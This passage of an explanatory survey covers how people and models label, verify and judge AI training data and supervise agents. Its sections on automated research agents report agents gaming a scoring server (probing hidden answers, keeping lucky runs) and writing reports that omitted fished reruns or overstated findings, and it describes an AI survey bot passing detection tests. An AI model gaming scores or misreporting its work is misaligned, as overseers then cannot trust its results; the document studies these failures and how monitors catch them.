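| Semi-automatic | The model did the obvious objects and people added the rest | 34 s | 5.9 million |
| Automatic | The model | None | About 1.1 billion |

The 10.2 million masks from the first two stages would have taken people between 40,000 and 96,000 hours, at 14 to 34 seconds each. All 1.1 billion would have taken them more than four million hours, even at 14 seconds each. The model made 99.1% of the masks automatically, and Meta released only those.

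To check the quality of the masks, annotators corrected all of the roughly 50,000 in 500 randomly chosen pictures. Meta then measured the *intersection over union* of each mask before and after correction, which is the area the two versions share divided by the total area they cover. If two masks of 100 pixels share 95 pixels, the figure is 95/105, or about 90%. The intersection over union was above 90% for 94% of the masks, while earlier research had put agreement between human annotators at 85–91%.

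That comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The annotators were editing the model's own masks with the model's help, so the two versions were bound to be similar. The comparison also leaves out any object the model missed entirely. A training result is better evidence, since a model trained only on the automatic masks did nearly as well as one trained on all the masks.

Good labels can't make up for missing photographs. Only 0.9% of the photographs came from low-income countries, though this was about twice the share in the older collections Meta used for comparison.

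The same approach has worked for video, where software can carry a mask from one frame to the next. *SAM 2* (2024) reports that annotation time fell from 37.8 seconds per frame to 4.5. *SurgSLOT* (2025) reports that annotation of surgical videos rose from 3 masks a minute to 26 when people labelled a few frames of each video and corrected the model's masks for the rest.

### Models that check the labels

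Meta's next version had a harder task. Given a short phrase such as "striped cat", it has to find every matching object in a picture. A label can now be wrong because a mask is bad or because an object has no mask at all, so there is much more to check. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe how Meta handed most of the checking to AI *verifiers*. (A verifier is a person or model that accepts or rejects another's work.) Each picture goes through five steps:

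1. A model proposes phrases, including some for things that aren't in the picture.
2. SAM 3 draws a mask for every object that seems to match a phrase.
3. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask.
4. A verifier checks whether any matching object still lacks a mask.
5. If the labels are incomplete, a person adds, removes or redraws masks, or rejects the phrase as too vague.

People did all the checking for the first 4.3 million pairs of pictures and phrases. Meta then used their decisions to train versions of Llama 3.2, its language model, to do the third and fourth steps. From then on, people spent their time mainly on the pairs that failed. This is a simple form of *routing*, which means deciding whether a person or a model should judge each item. The next phase added 122 million pairs, and Meta retrained SAM 3 six times during it.

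Carion and colleagues measured the time savings on pictures of food and drink, a subject on which they hadn't trained the verifiers.

| Human time per phrase | People check | AI verifiers check |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matches something in the picture | 207 s | 152 s |
| Phrase matches nothing | 30 s | 6 s |
| Average for Meta's mix of phrases | 50 s | 23 s |

The verifiers more than doubled the annotators' output, mainly because 88.5% of the phrases in Meta's data matched nothing. If half the phrases had matched something, output would have risen by only about 50%. Phrases that match nothing are still useful because they teach the model not to find things that aren't there. In one test, adding 30 of them per picture raised the model's score from 28.3 to 43.0.

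Software proposals don't always save time. When people labelled videos by checking and correcting SAM 3's suggestions, they took 40% longer than when they started from the phrase alone, but they found 9% more objects.

The verifiers also made the labels more accurate. Carion and colleagues use a score out of 100 that combines how well the masks fit with how reliably the system recognizes that an object is present. SAM 3 scored 54.0 alone, 61.2 when the verifier that checks for missing objects decided whether the object was present, and 62.3 when the other verifier also removed bad masks. People scored 72.8, so the verifiers closed a little under half of the gap between SAM 3 and people.

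A further experiment tested whether a model could learn a new subject from labels that no person had checked. The researchers removed pictures of food and drink from the training data for both SAM 3 and its verifiers, then generated labels for those pictures automatically. Labels that passed the AI verifiers were slightly less useful than human-checked ones at first but eventually caught up, while unverified labels were much worse.

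Across all subjects, labels produced jointly by people and verifiers were still more valuable than fully automatic ones. Adding the automatic labels to existing public data raised a test model's score from 23.7 to 32.8. Adding the joint labels instead raised it to 45.5, and adding both raised it to 47.4.

Carion and colleagues report that the AI verifiers were at least as accurate as human ones. But when a verifier wrongly accepts a label, no person corrects it, just as a robot that fails to detect its own mistake never calls the operator. The verifier that looks for missing objects also needed some human-labelled examples from each new subject area, so a project that moves into a new area needs people again, at least for a while.

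### Finding the part to repair

Better labels can show that a system is failing without showing which part of it to repair. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, had Mechanical Turk workers investigate this for a system that writes captions for photographs. The system had three parts:

- The *visual detector* lists words for what it finds in the picture, with a confidence score for each. It knows only 1,000 words.
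- The *language model* turns those words into 500 likely captions. It has no access to the picture.
- The *reranker* compares the captions with the picture and picks one.

One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. All three contributed to the mistake, so an engineer couldn't sensibly attribute it to just one.

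Repairing a part can even make the caption worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. With a corrected list of words, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. An engineer who measured only the detector's accuracy would have counted this repair as an improvement.

Nushi and colleagues therefore had people correct the output of one component and left the rest of the system unchanged. Workers first rated the original captions. For the detector, they then added missing words to its list and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they marked captions that made no sense or read badly. They did this without seeing the picture because the model couldn't see it either. For the reranker, they chose up to three of its ten best captions, and the majority choice won. The researchers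 put each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components, and had workers rate the new captions.

The test used 1,000 pictures, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most workers gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Part repaired by people | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Cost of the repair work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | $450 |
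| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | $1,600 |

Rating the captions cost another $250. The system's designers had assumed the detector was the part most worth improving, so spending $1,850 may have saved them months of work on the wrong part.

The results also show that the parts interfere with one another. Correcting only the objects on the detector's list brought the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both objects and activities. The language model often couldn't use the corrected activities and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". Better activity detection would therefore help little until the language model improved. The reranker was also limited by the captions it received, because for 19.2% of the pictures most workers said that none of the ten fitted.

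These figures measure the benefit of a nearly perfect component, which may be impossible to build. A person choosing among ten captions understands the photograph, and that understanding was most of the system's task. Nushi and colleagues suggest feeding only some of the human corrections back into the system to estimate the effect of a more realistic improvement.

The method also needs parts whose inputs and outputs people can read. A single model that goes straight from pixels to a caption has no intermediate word list to correct, but many newer systems pass text between several models and tools. In LLM-Modulo, for example, an engineer could replace one critic with a person and measure how many more plans succeed.

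### Agents that run the experiments

Nushi and colleagues had to pay workers to score every repair. If a program can do the scoring, an AI agent can try one repair after another without waiting for anybody.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this on a research problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*. The aim is to train a strong model well using labels from a weaker one that makes many mistakes. It is a small-scale version of a future difficulty, in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

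PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score, s is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and c is the strong model's score with correct labels. If w is 60%, s is 75%, and c is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each of which could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own isolated workspace. Each agent sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and shared findings with the others on a forum. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

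The comparison is a little unfair to the people. If they worked eight-hour days, they had about 112 hours in total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The $18,000 also excludes the researchers' time, including their substantial effort to make the tests hard to cheat on. Even so, the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is much too large to be explained by these differences.

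The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these separate directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress, much as workers lose their independence when they see one another's answers. In early trials, the agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing than when they organized the work themselves. When they organized it themselves, they started with experiments that needed little compute and moved to full training only if an idea looked promising.

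The methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, about double the human result for coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but worsened the coding results.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system produced no statistically significant improvement. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method in that trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Nobody seems to have reported a full-scale trial of the method that scored 0.97.

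### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, they had to judge whether answers were correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model treat that answer as correct. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging to see which ones worked. These tricks produce correct answers but don't show how to learn from a weak teacher.

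In another trick, the agents used the scoring server to extract the hidden answers to the five questions they were least sure of. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one and submitted again. If the score went up, the new answer was right.

They also exploited luck. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because training involves random choices. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 otherwise identical runs will, on average, score almost 1.9 points above the mean. In the extreme case, an agent tried many random starting values, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.

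Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At higher limits, the agents rationed their submissions and carried on. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The researchers recommend retesting every promising idea on data the agents have never been able to score themselves against.

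In a follow-up, Anthropic also automated some of the checking. Agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of models, including deception and flattery, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before it ran. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempted cheating in 39, or 2.4%.

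Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because these agents still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, though later models may not. The 2.4% is therefore best read as a minimum.

The follow-up also produced a better result at full scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The best one used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the scores come from benchmarks and simulated conversations, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

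### Research without an easy score to climb

Anthropic chose its first problem partly because a program could score it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave agents a more open-ended assignment, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of specialized chip time to invent a new way of training language models. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

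Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training times, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

The agents' own write-ups were more favorable. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. They acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own. Both reports also presented old ideas as new. Epoch's researchers found these problems by checking the work closely, which takes up some of the time that the agents are supposed to save.

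Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. This suggests that a shortage of ideas wasn't the only problem.

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standard for employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count such work as failed, because an employee who submitted it would have to revise it.

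One of the mistakes, blaming the tested models for a fault in the test, would have been familiar to Nushi and colleagues. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the final report might well have believed that finding.

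These results go out of date quickly. METR, which measures what AI models can do, updated its evaluations in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Epoch repeated its test of everyday work the same month with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

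Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first attempt, so the lack of any passes is less bad than it sounds. Epoch now partly automates that job. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the test will always consist of work they can't yet do.

The models' weaknesses on the research tasks are more informative than their pass rate. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model that decides whether to keep its own change may reject the better version.

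## People and models judging language-model answers

No simple test can determine whether a letter of condolence is well written, so developers have traditionally paid workers to compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers increasingly use models to judge chatbots' answers during training, even though models are biased towards their own output.

### From comparisons to a reward model

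A *reward model* learns from these choices how to score new answers. During training, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The workers' choices can therefore influence far more answers than the workers read.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. A standard formula turns two of these numbers into the probability that a worker prefers answer A to answer B:

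P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the worker chooses A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. For each pair in the training data, the penalty is −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the worker's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the worker chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty.

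Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A worker's choice likewise shows only which answer is better, and both answers could be wrong. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), most reward models also assume an idealized setting in which each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. A figure of 73% could mean that everyone slightly prefers A or that 27% of people consistently want B, and the formula gives A the higher score in both cases.

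The formula dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI later applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

Buying comparisons has become a large business. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks. The supplier delivers a batch each week, and the buyer often throws out much of the early work while they are still settling the instructions. The answers being compared should come from a recent version of the model in training, because different models have different habits, so a developer can't buy one large set and reuse it for years. Meta, for example, collected data for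 its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

Workers often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this rating to a choice of one answer over the other before training. These choices are also biased. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, flattery and a strong opening. A reward model can learn all of these biases, and the chatbot can then learn them from it.

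### What training uses now

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes using rubrics, which break quality into separate criteria. A rubric for a question about painkillers might have one criterion for giving the maximum dose and another for warning about alcohol. A language model checks each criterion, and the software combines the results into one score.

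Some reward models are trained entirely on other models' judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each answer against a rubric, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the median score for each criterion. If three models give 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1, so a mistaken 0 from one model has no effect. If two of the three make the same mistake, the smaller model is trained on it.

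People still do some of this work at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, says the company engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert writes that the balance between human and model preferences in the latest systems is unknown. Academic studies have found that preferences generated by models perform about as well as human ones, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

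### Sending people the doubtful cases

Human labels cost far more than model labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 530 human labels of TikTok comments cost $44, or about 8 cents each, while the model labels cost about a tenth of a cent each. Comparing two long answers takes more effort than labelling a comment, and *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, puts the upper end at 67 cents per human comparison.

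Routing saves money only if the software can tell which pairs need a person. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use the reward model itself to find the doubtful pairs:

1. A general-purpose language model chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. The software trains a reward model on those choices.
3. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score, then sorts the pairs by this gap.
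4. People judge a batch of pairs near the bottom of the list. If the gap is strongly negative, the software reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. The software trains a new reward model on the human labels and the pairs with wide gaps, and the cycle starts again from step 3.

The method works because the reward model learns the patterns in most of the language model's choices, so a label that conflicts with those patterns is probably a mistake. If the software treated a gap of 2.5 or more in either direction as safe, it would keep a label with a gap of 3, reverse one with a gap of −3, and send one with a gap of −0.2 to a person.

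The human labels are few, so the thousands of model labels could easily outweigh them in training. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues repeat each human label four times in the training data and leave out many of the doubtful model labels. In a test that started from the labels of GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Without these two steps, the same number of human labels raised it only to 75.8%, about the same as using no human labels.

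The main tests used GPT-4o, the larger model, and two public collections of comparisons. For one collection, which contains 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers, the table gives the share of test questions on which a judge model preferred the chatbot's answer after preference training to its answer before. The costs are rough estimates based on the prices above and exclude computing for training.

| Who labelled the pairs | Estimated cost of labels | Wins against the earlier chatbot |
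|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | $190 | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging a random 6% | $6,600 | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging a chosen 6% | $6,500 | 58.1% |
| People alone | $108,000 | 55.7% |

Routing beat both all-model and all-human labelling here, and again on the Reddit summaries, with 62.3% against 59.2% and 60.2% respectively. At these prices it would cost about 94% less than using people alone. The comparison with random selection shows that the choice of pairs mattered, since both versions used the same number of human labels.

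However, the labels that stood in for people's judgments in this experiment were unusually consistent. Xu and colleagues took human labels from the public collections, where many are wrong. They trained a reward model on all of them, reversed the 25% of chatbot labels that conflicted with its predictions, and treated the result as the truth. Real annotators would have made more mistakes, especially on the hardest pairs. The correction also favoured the method, because one reward model helped define the right answers that another was then used to find.

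A wide gap also means only that a label fits the language model's usual pattern. If GPT-4o always favoured the longer summary, those labels would have wide gaps and people would rarely see them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the wide-gap pairs at the start, less than 0.1% of the data. For the chatbot collection, that is at most 161 pairs, enough to reveal a general misunderstanding of the task but possibly too few to expose a bias that affects one kind of question. *JABER* (2026) points out that existing routing methods don't directly address how to check a label when people and models share a persistent bias.

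The developer also has to decide how doubtful a label should be before a person sees it. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) bases this decision on cost in content moderation. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when the model's chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of a missed error, exceeds the cost of the review. The paper sets the cost of a review at 0.64 times that of a missed error, so a review is worthwhile only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If a missed error cost ten times as much and the review cost stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 6.4%.

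Doubtful cases can also go to a stronger model first. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a cheap model to judge pairs of answers and passes a pair to a more expensive model when the cheap one's confidence is low. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80%, partly by declining to judge about a fifth of the pairs. Someone would still have to judge those.

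### Judging with a model's help

A person who receives the hardest cases may not be able to judge them alone. For example, a program can look right and still contain a serious security hole. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that quotes passages of code and comments on what is wrong with them.

To create training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs from being too obvious. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had identified it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

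For comparison, contractors also reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still found substantially more of the inserted bugs. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also formed teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. The results for natural errors were:

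| Reviewer | Completeness of the review | False alarms and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as the team | Most |
| Person starting from CriticGPT's comments | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

The team found no more problems than the model did, but it raised fewer false alarms. This fits how the contractors worked, since they mainly filtered the model's list, often deleting comments and less often adding them.

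A critic that makes more comments finds more real bugs and invents more false ones. CriticGPT deals with this by writing several versions of a critique and choosing the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of comments

If one critique has four comments and scores 3.0 while another has two and scores 3.4, a length bonus of 0.1 per comment favours the shorter one, 3.6 to 3.4. A bonus of 0.3 per comment favours the longer one, 4.2 to 4.0. McAleese and colleagues don't know which bonus would produce the best training data.

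They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a contractor who reads a criticism may be inclined to accept it. Even so, the critic found problems that the first contractors had missed.

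Evidence from 2025 suggests that a person and a model together can outperform either alone when the person has better tools. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used people and language models to build a collection of 26 million comparisons. People labelled a small set of pairs, which the software used to find the reward model's weak spots. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong, the software retrieved up to eight similar pairs for language models to label, and fewer where the reward model was right and confident. The language models received similar human-labelled examples before labelling each pair.

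Liu and colleagues then measured how much different kinds of labelling improved a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

| Who checked the new comparisons | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Language models alone (separate test) | +0.1 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| People who also had a model's notes on what to look for | +1.1 |
| People who also had search engines and language models | +3.2 |

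Unaided people were hardly better than unaided models, and their gain of 0.4 points could be noise, because the sets of pairs used in the three human tests had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment began. The gain with the full set of tools was much too large to be explained this way. The annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run code, but they made the final decision themselves. This result comes from only one round of a longer process, and it measures the resulting reward model rather than the annotators' accuracy. Still, it agrees with what Abels and Lenaerts found for mixed groups of people and models.

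Liu and colleagues call all of this human annotation, and they forbid annotators to rely entirely on a language model. This rule is harder to enforce for a requester who hires strangers online.

### Workers who let a model do the job

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarize research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to help detect pasted text and trained a classifier to recognize machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarizing is especially easy to hand to a chatbot, so the rate for other tasks may differ, as the researchers acknowledge. But models are now far more capable than they were in 2023, and workers paid by the task still have the same incentive to use them.

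This undermines voting because several workers may consult the same model. Suppose that 40% of workers copy one chatbot's answer and that it gives all of them the same one. With three voters, the chance that at least two have copied it is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

So the chatbot alone determines 35% of the votes, or 32% with five voters. A requester who pays five people for independent opinions would often get one model's opinion instead. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, study the related worry that survey participants who use language models will give increasingly similar answers.

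Requesters have traditionally used test questions to catch careless workers and bots. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that completes surveys by itself and tried it on a wide range of these tests. They included logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which ask for something that a machine can do easily and most people can't, so completing the task reveals a bot. The respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

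Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's tests is much easier for an AI respondent than staying undetected on a recruitment platform. Companies such as Prolific track each participant's identity, device and behaviour over time. An AI respondent would have to build up a believable history there, which Westwood didn't test. He also withheld his code, so others can't reproduce the result. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

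The objection still holds for bots. It is less reassuring about real workers who paste questions into a chatbot, because their identity and account history are genuine. Rothschild and colleagues say that researchers have well-tested ways to detect and reduce this, but those methods mostly concern written answers, and a worker who compares two chatbot replies may submit only a click.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

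Many labelling systems show workers a model's answer and pay them to correct it. This saves time, but it also lets workers earn money by simply accepting every answer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that preventing this by paying only for correct labels gets increasingly expensive as the model improves.

Suppose a worker values the effort of checking a label at 2 cents, and checking always reveals a mistake if there is one. The worker gets a bonus for every correct label. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a worker who never checks still earns the bonus on 90% of labels. Checking adds an average of 10% of the bonus per label, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is more than 20 cents.

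| Model's error rate | Bonus needed per correct label | Bonuses for 1,000 labels | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 cents | $200 | 100 |
| 1% | $2 | $2,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | $20 | $20,000 | 1 |

Each time the model's error rate falls by a factor of ten, the requester pays ten times as much to have a tenth as many errors corrected. Yin and colleagues call this *incentive collapse*. They prove that whenever pay rises in proportion to the number of correct labels, the cost of keeping workers attentive grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the model's error rate.

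The minimum still grows without limit as the error rate p falls under any payment rule based only on accuracy, including one with large prizes for near-perfect work, though the proven minimum rises more slowly. For workers who are indifferent to risk, it is proportional to the logarithm of 1/p, which triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. Checking a random sample of labels doesn't avoid the problem, because the model is usually right in the sample too. The proof also covers bonuses for agreeing with other workers, which Legion paid its crowd.

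Their solution is for the requester to plant wrong answers in a small, random share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. Workers can't tell which tasks these are without checking, so they have to check them all. In the example, if 5% of tasks contain a planted mistake, a bonus of just over 40 cents is enough, since 5% of 40 cents is 2 cents. This works however rarely the model makes mistakes by itself.

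The expected payment per task is

w₀ + ρ × b × q

where w₀ is the basic fee, ρ is the share of tasks with planted mistakes, b is the bonus, and q is the chance that the worker corrects a mistake. With a basic fee of 10 cents, this comes to 10 + 0.05 × 40 × 1 = 12 cents. Planted tasks produce no new labels, so 1,000 useful labels require about 1,053 tasks. The bonuses then cost about $21 and the basic fees for the extra tasks about $5. That is far less than $2,000 for a model that is wrong 1% of the time, though the requester also has to prepare the planted mistakes. Planting fewer of them wastes fewer tasks but requires a larger bonus for each one, and workers who dislike gambling on a rare bonus would want more still.

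In simulations, Yin and colleagues combined planted mistakes with careful selection of which items to label. They report savings of about 80% on estimating voters' opinions and 70% on a question about proteins, compared with equally precise methods. The savings depend on an assumed formula for how hard people work. No real workers took part, and real workers may be careful because they take pride in the job or fear losing it.

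Planted mistakes also have to look natural, or workers will learn to recognize them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. This method suits labels with a definite right answer but is harder to apply to preferences. A requester can plant a factual error in an answer, but can't prove that a worker was wrong to prefer the livelier of two good poems. Paying for "correct" preferences could also teach workers to guess what the requester likes.

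### Cheaper judges with shared biases

A developer might prefer to use models as judges instead of workers because models cost less, don't get tired, and can be more consistent than individual people. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared OpenAI's o3 with 468 paid workers who rated 900 chatbot answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.583 against the average human rating, while individual workers scored 0.320 against the average of the others. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements themselves, they tended to agree with o3's ratings.

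High agreement can hide a systematic error. *EuroExec* (2026) also found that a model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, correlated better with people than people did with one another, but that it overrated the best systems and underrated the worst. Exaggerating the differences between systems hardly lowers the correlation. If people give three systems 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 and a model gives them 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is perfect, even though people rated the systems almost equally.

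Model judges can do worse where the subject requires expertise. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and medical specialists compared the same answers to doctors' questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best, but ranked the others quite differently. The average correlation was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, while a panel of models had a correlation of −0.067. The models also reported more decisive wins than the specialists.

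Manning, which publishes Lambert's textbook, describes human preferences as noisy with little bias and model preferences as biased with little noise. Suppose that one person's score for an answer is typically off by 1 point at random, and that a model always rates long answers 0.3 points too high. Averaging 16 people's scores reduces the random error to 1/√16, or 0.25 points, which is smaller than the model's error. Asking the model another thousand times leaves its error at 0.3. People are only relatively unbiased, though, since their taste for long or flattering answers doesn't average out either.

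Using many different models as judges helps less than one might hope, as Kohli found with nine. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on three sets of language questions that many people had already answered. When they counted only whether answers were right or wrong, the 32 were worth about two independent votes.

People disagree about many of these questions, so Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion. If a random sample of m people has an average squared error of J/m, a panel with an error of E is as accurate as a random sample of J/E people. By this measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the set of questions. Adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise the figure only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

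Li and colleagues made panels of five or seven judges 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. The replacements also increased the panels' diversity by 25–56%. The strongest models had been making many of the same mistakes, so including a second or third of them added little.

It is less clear how much these errors harm the chatbots that learn from them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training can tolerate erroneous rewards. McAleese and colleagues are more worried about consistent errors, because a chatbot can learn to exploit a bias shared by every judge. If every judge favours long answers, the chatbot will learn to write them, and its scores will rise whether or not people find the answers more useful. A developer can detect this by having people compare a random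 sample of the answers, including those the model judges all agree on. The check works only if those people form their own opinions, so the developer may need to plant some mistakes in that sample too.

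## Users supervising software agents that make their own plans

A developer can have hundreds of annotators check a chatbot's answers, but someone who has an AI agent book their travel usually has to check its work alone. The agent acts as the planner, dividing the request into steps, carrying them out in a browser or on a computer, and changing the plan when something fails. Like a robot or a driverless taxi, it needs a rule for when to ask a person for help. If it asks too often, the user might as well do the job, but an agent that rarely asks may buy the wrong ticket. The user also has to judge the agent's account of what it did, and the agent may act on a careless answer, as a Waymo car in Austin did when a human assistant misjudged a school bus's signals.

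### Booking a shuttle with Magentic-UI

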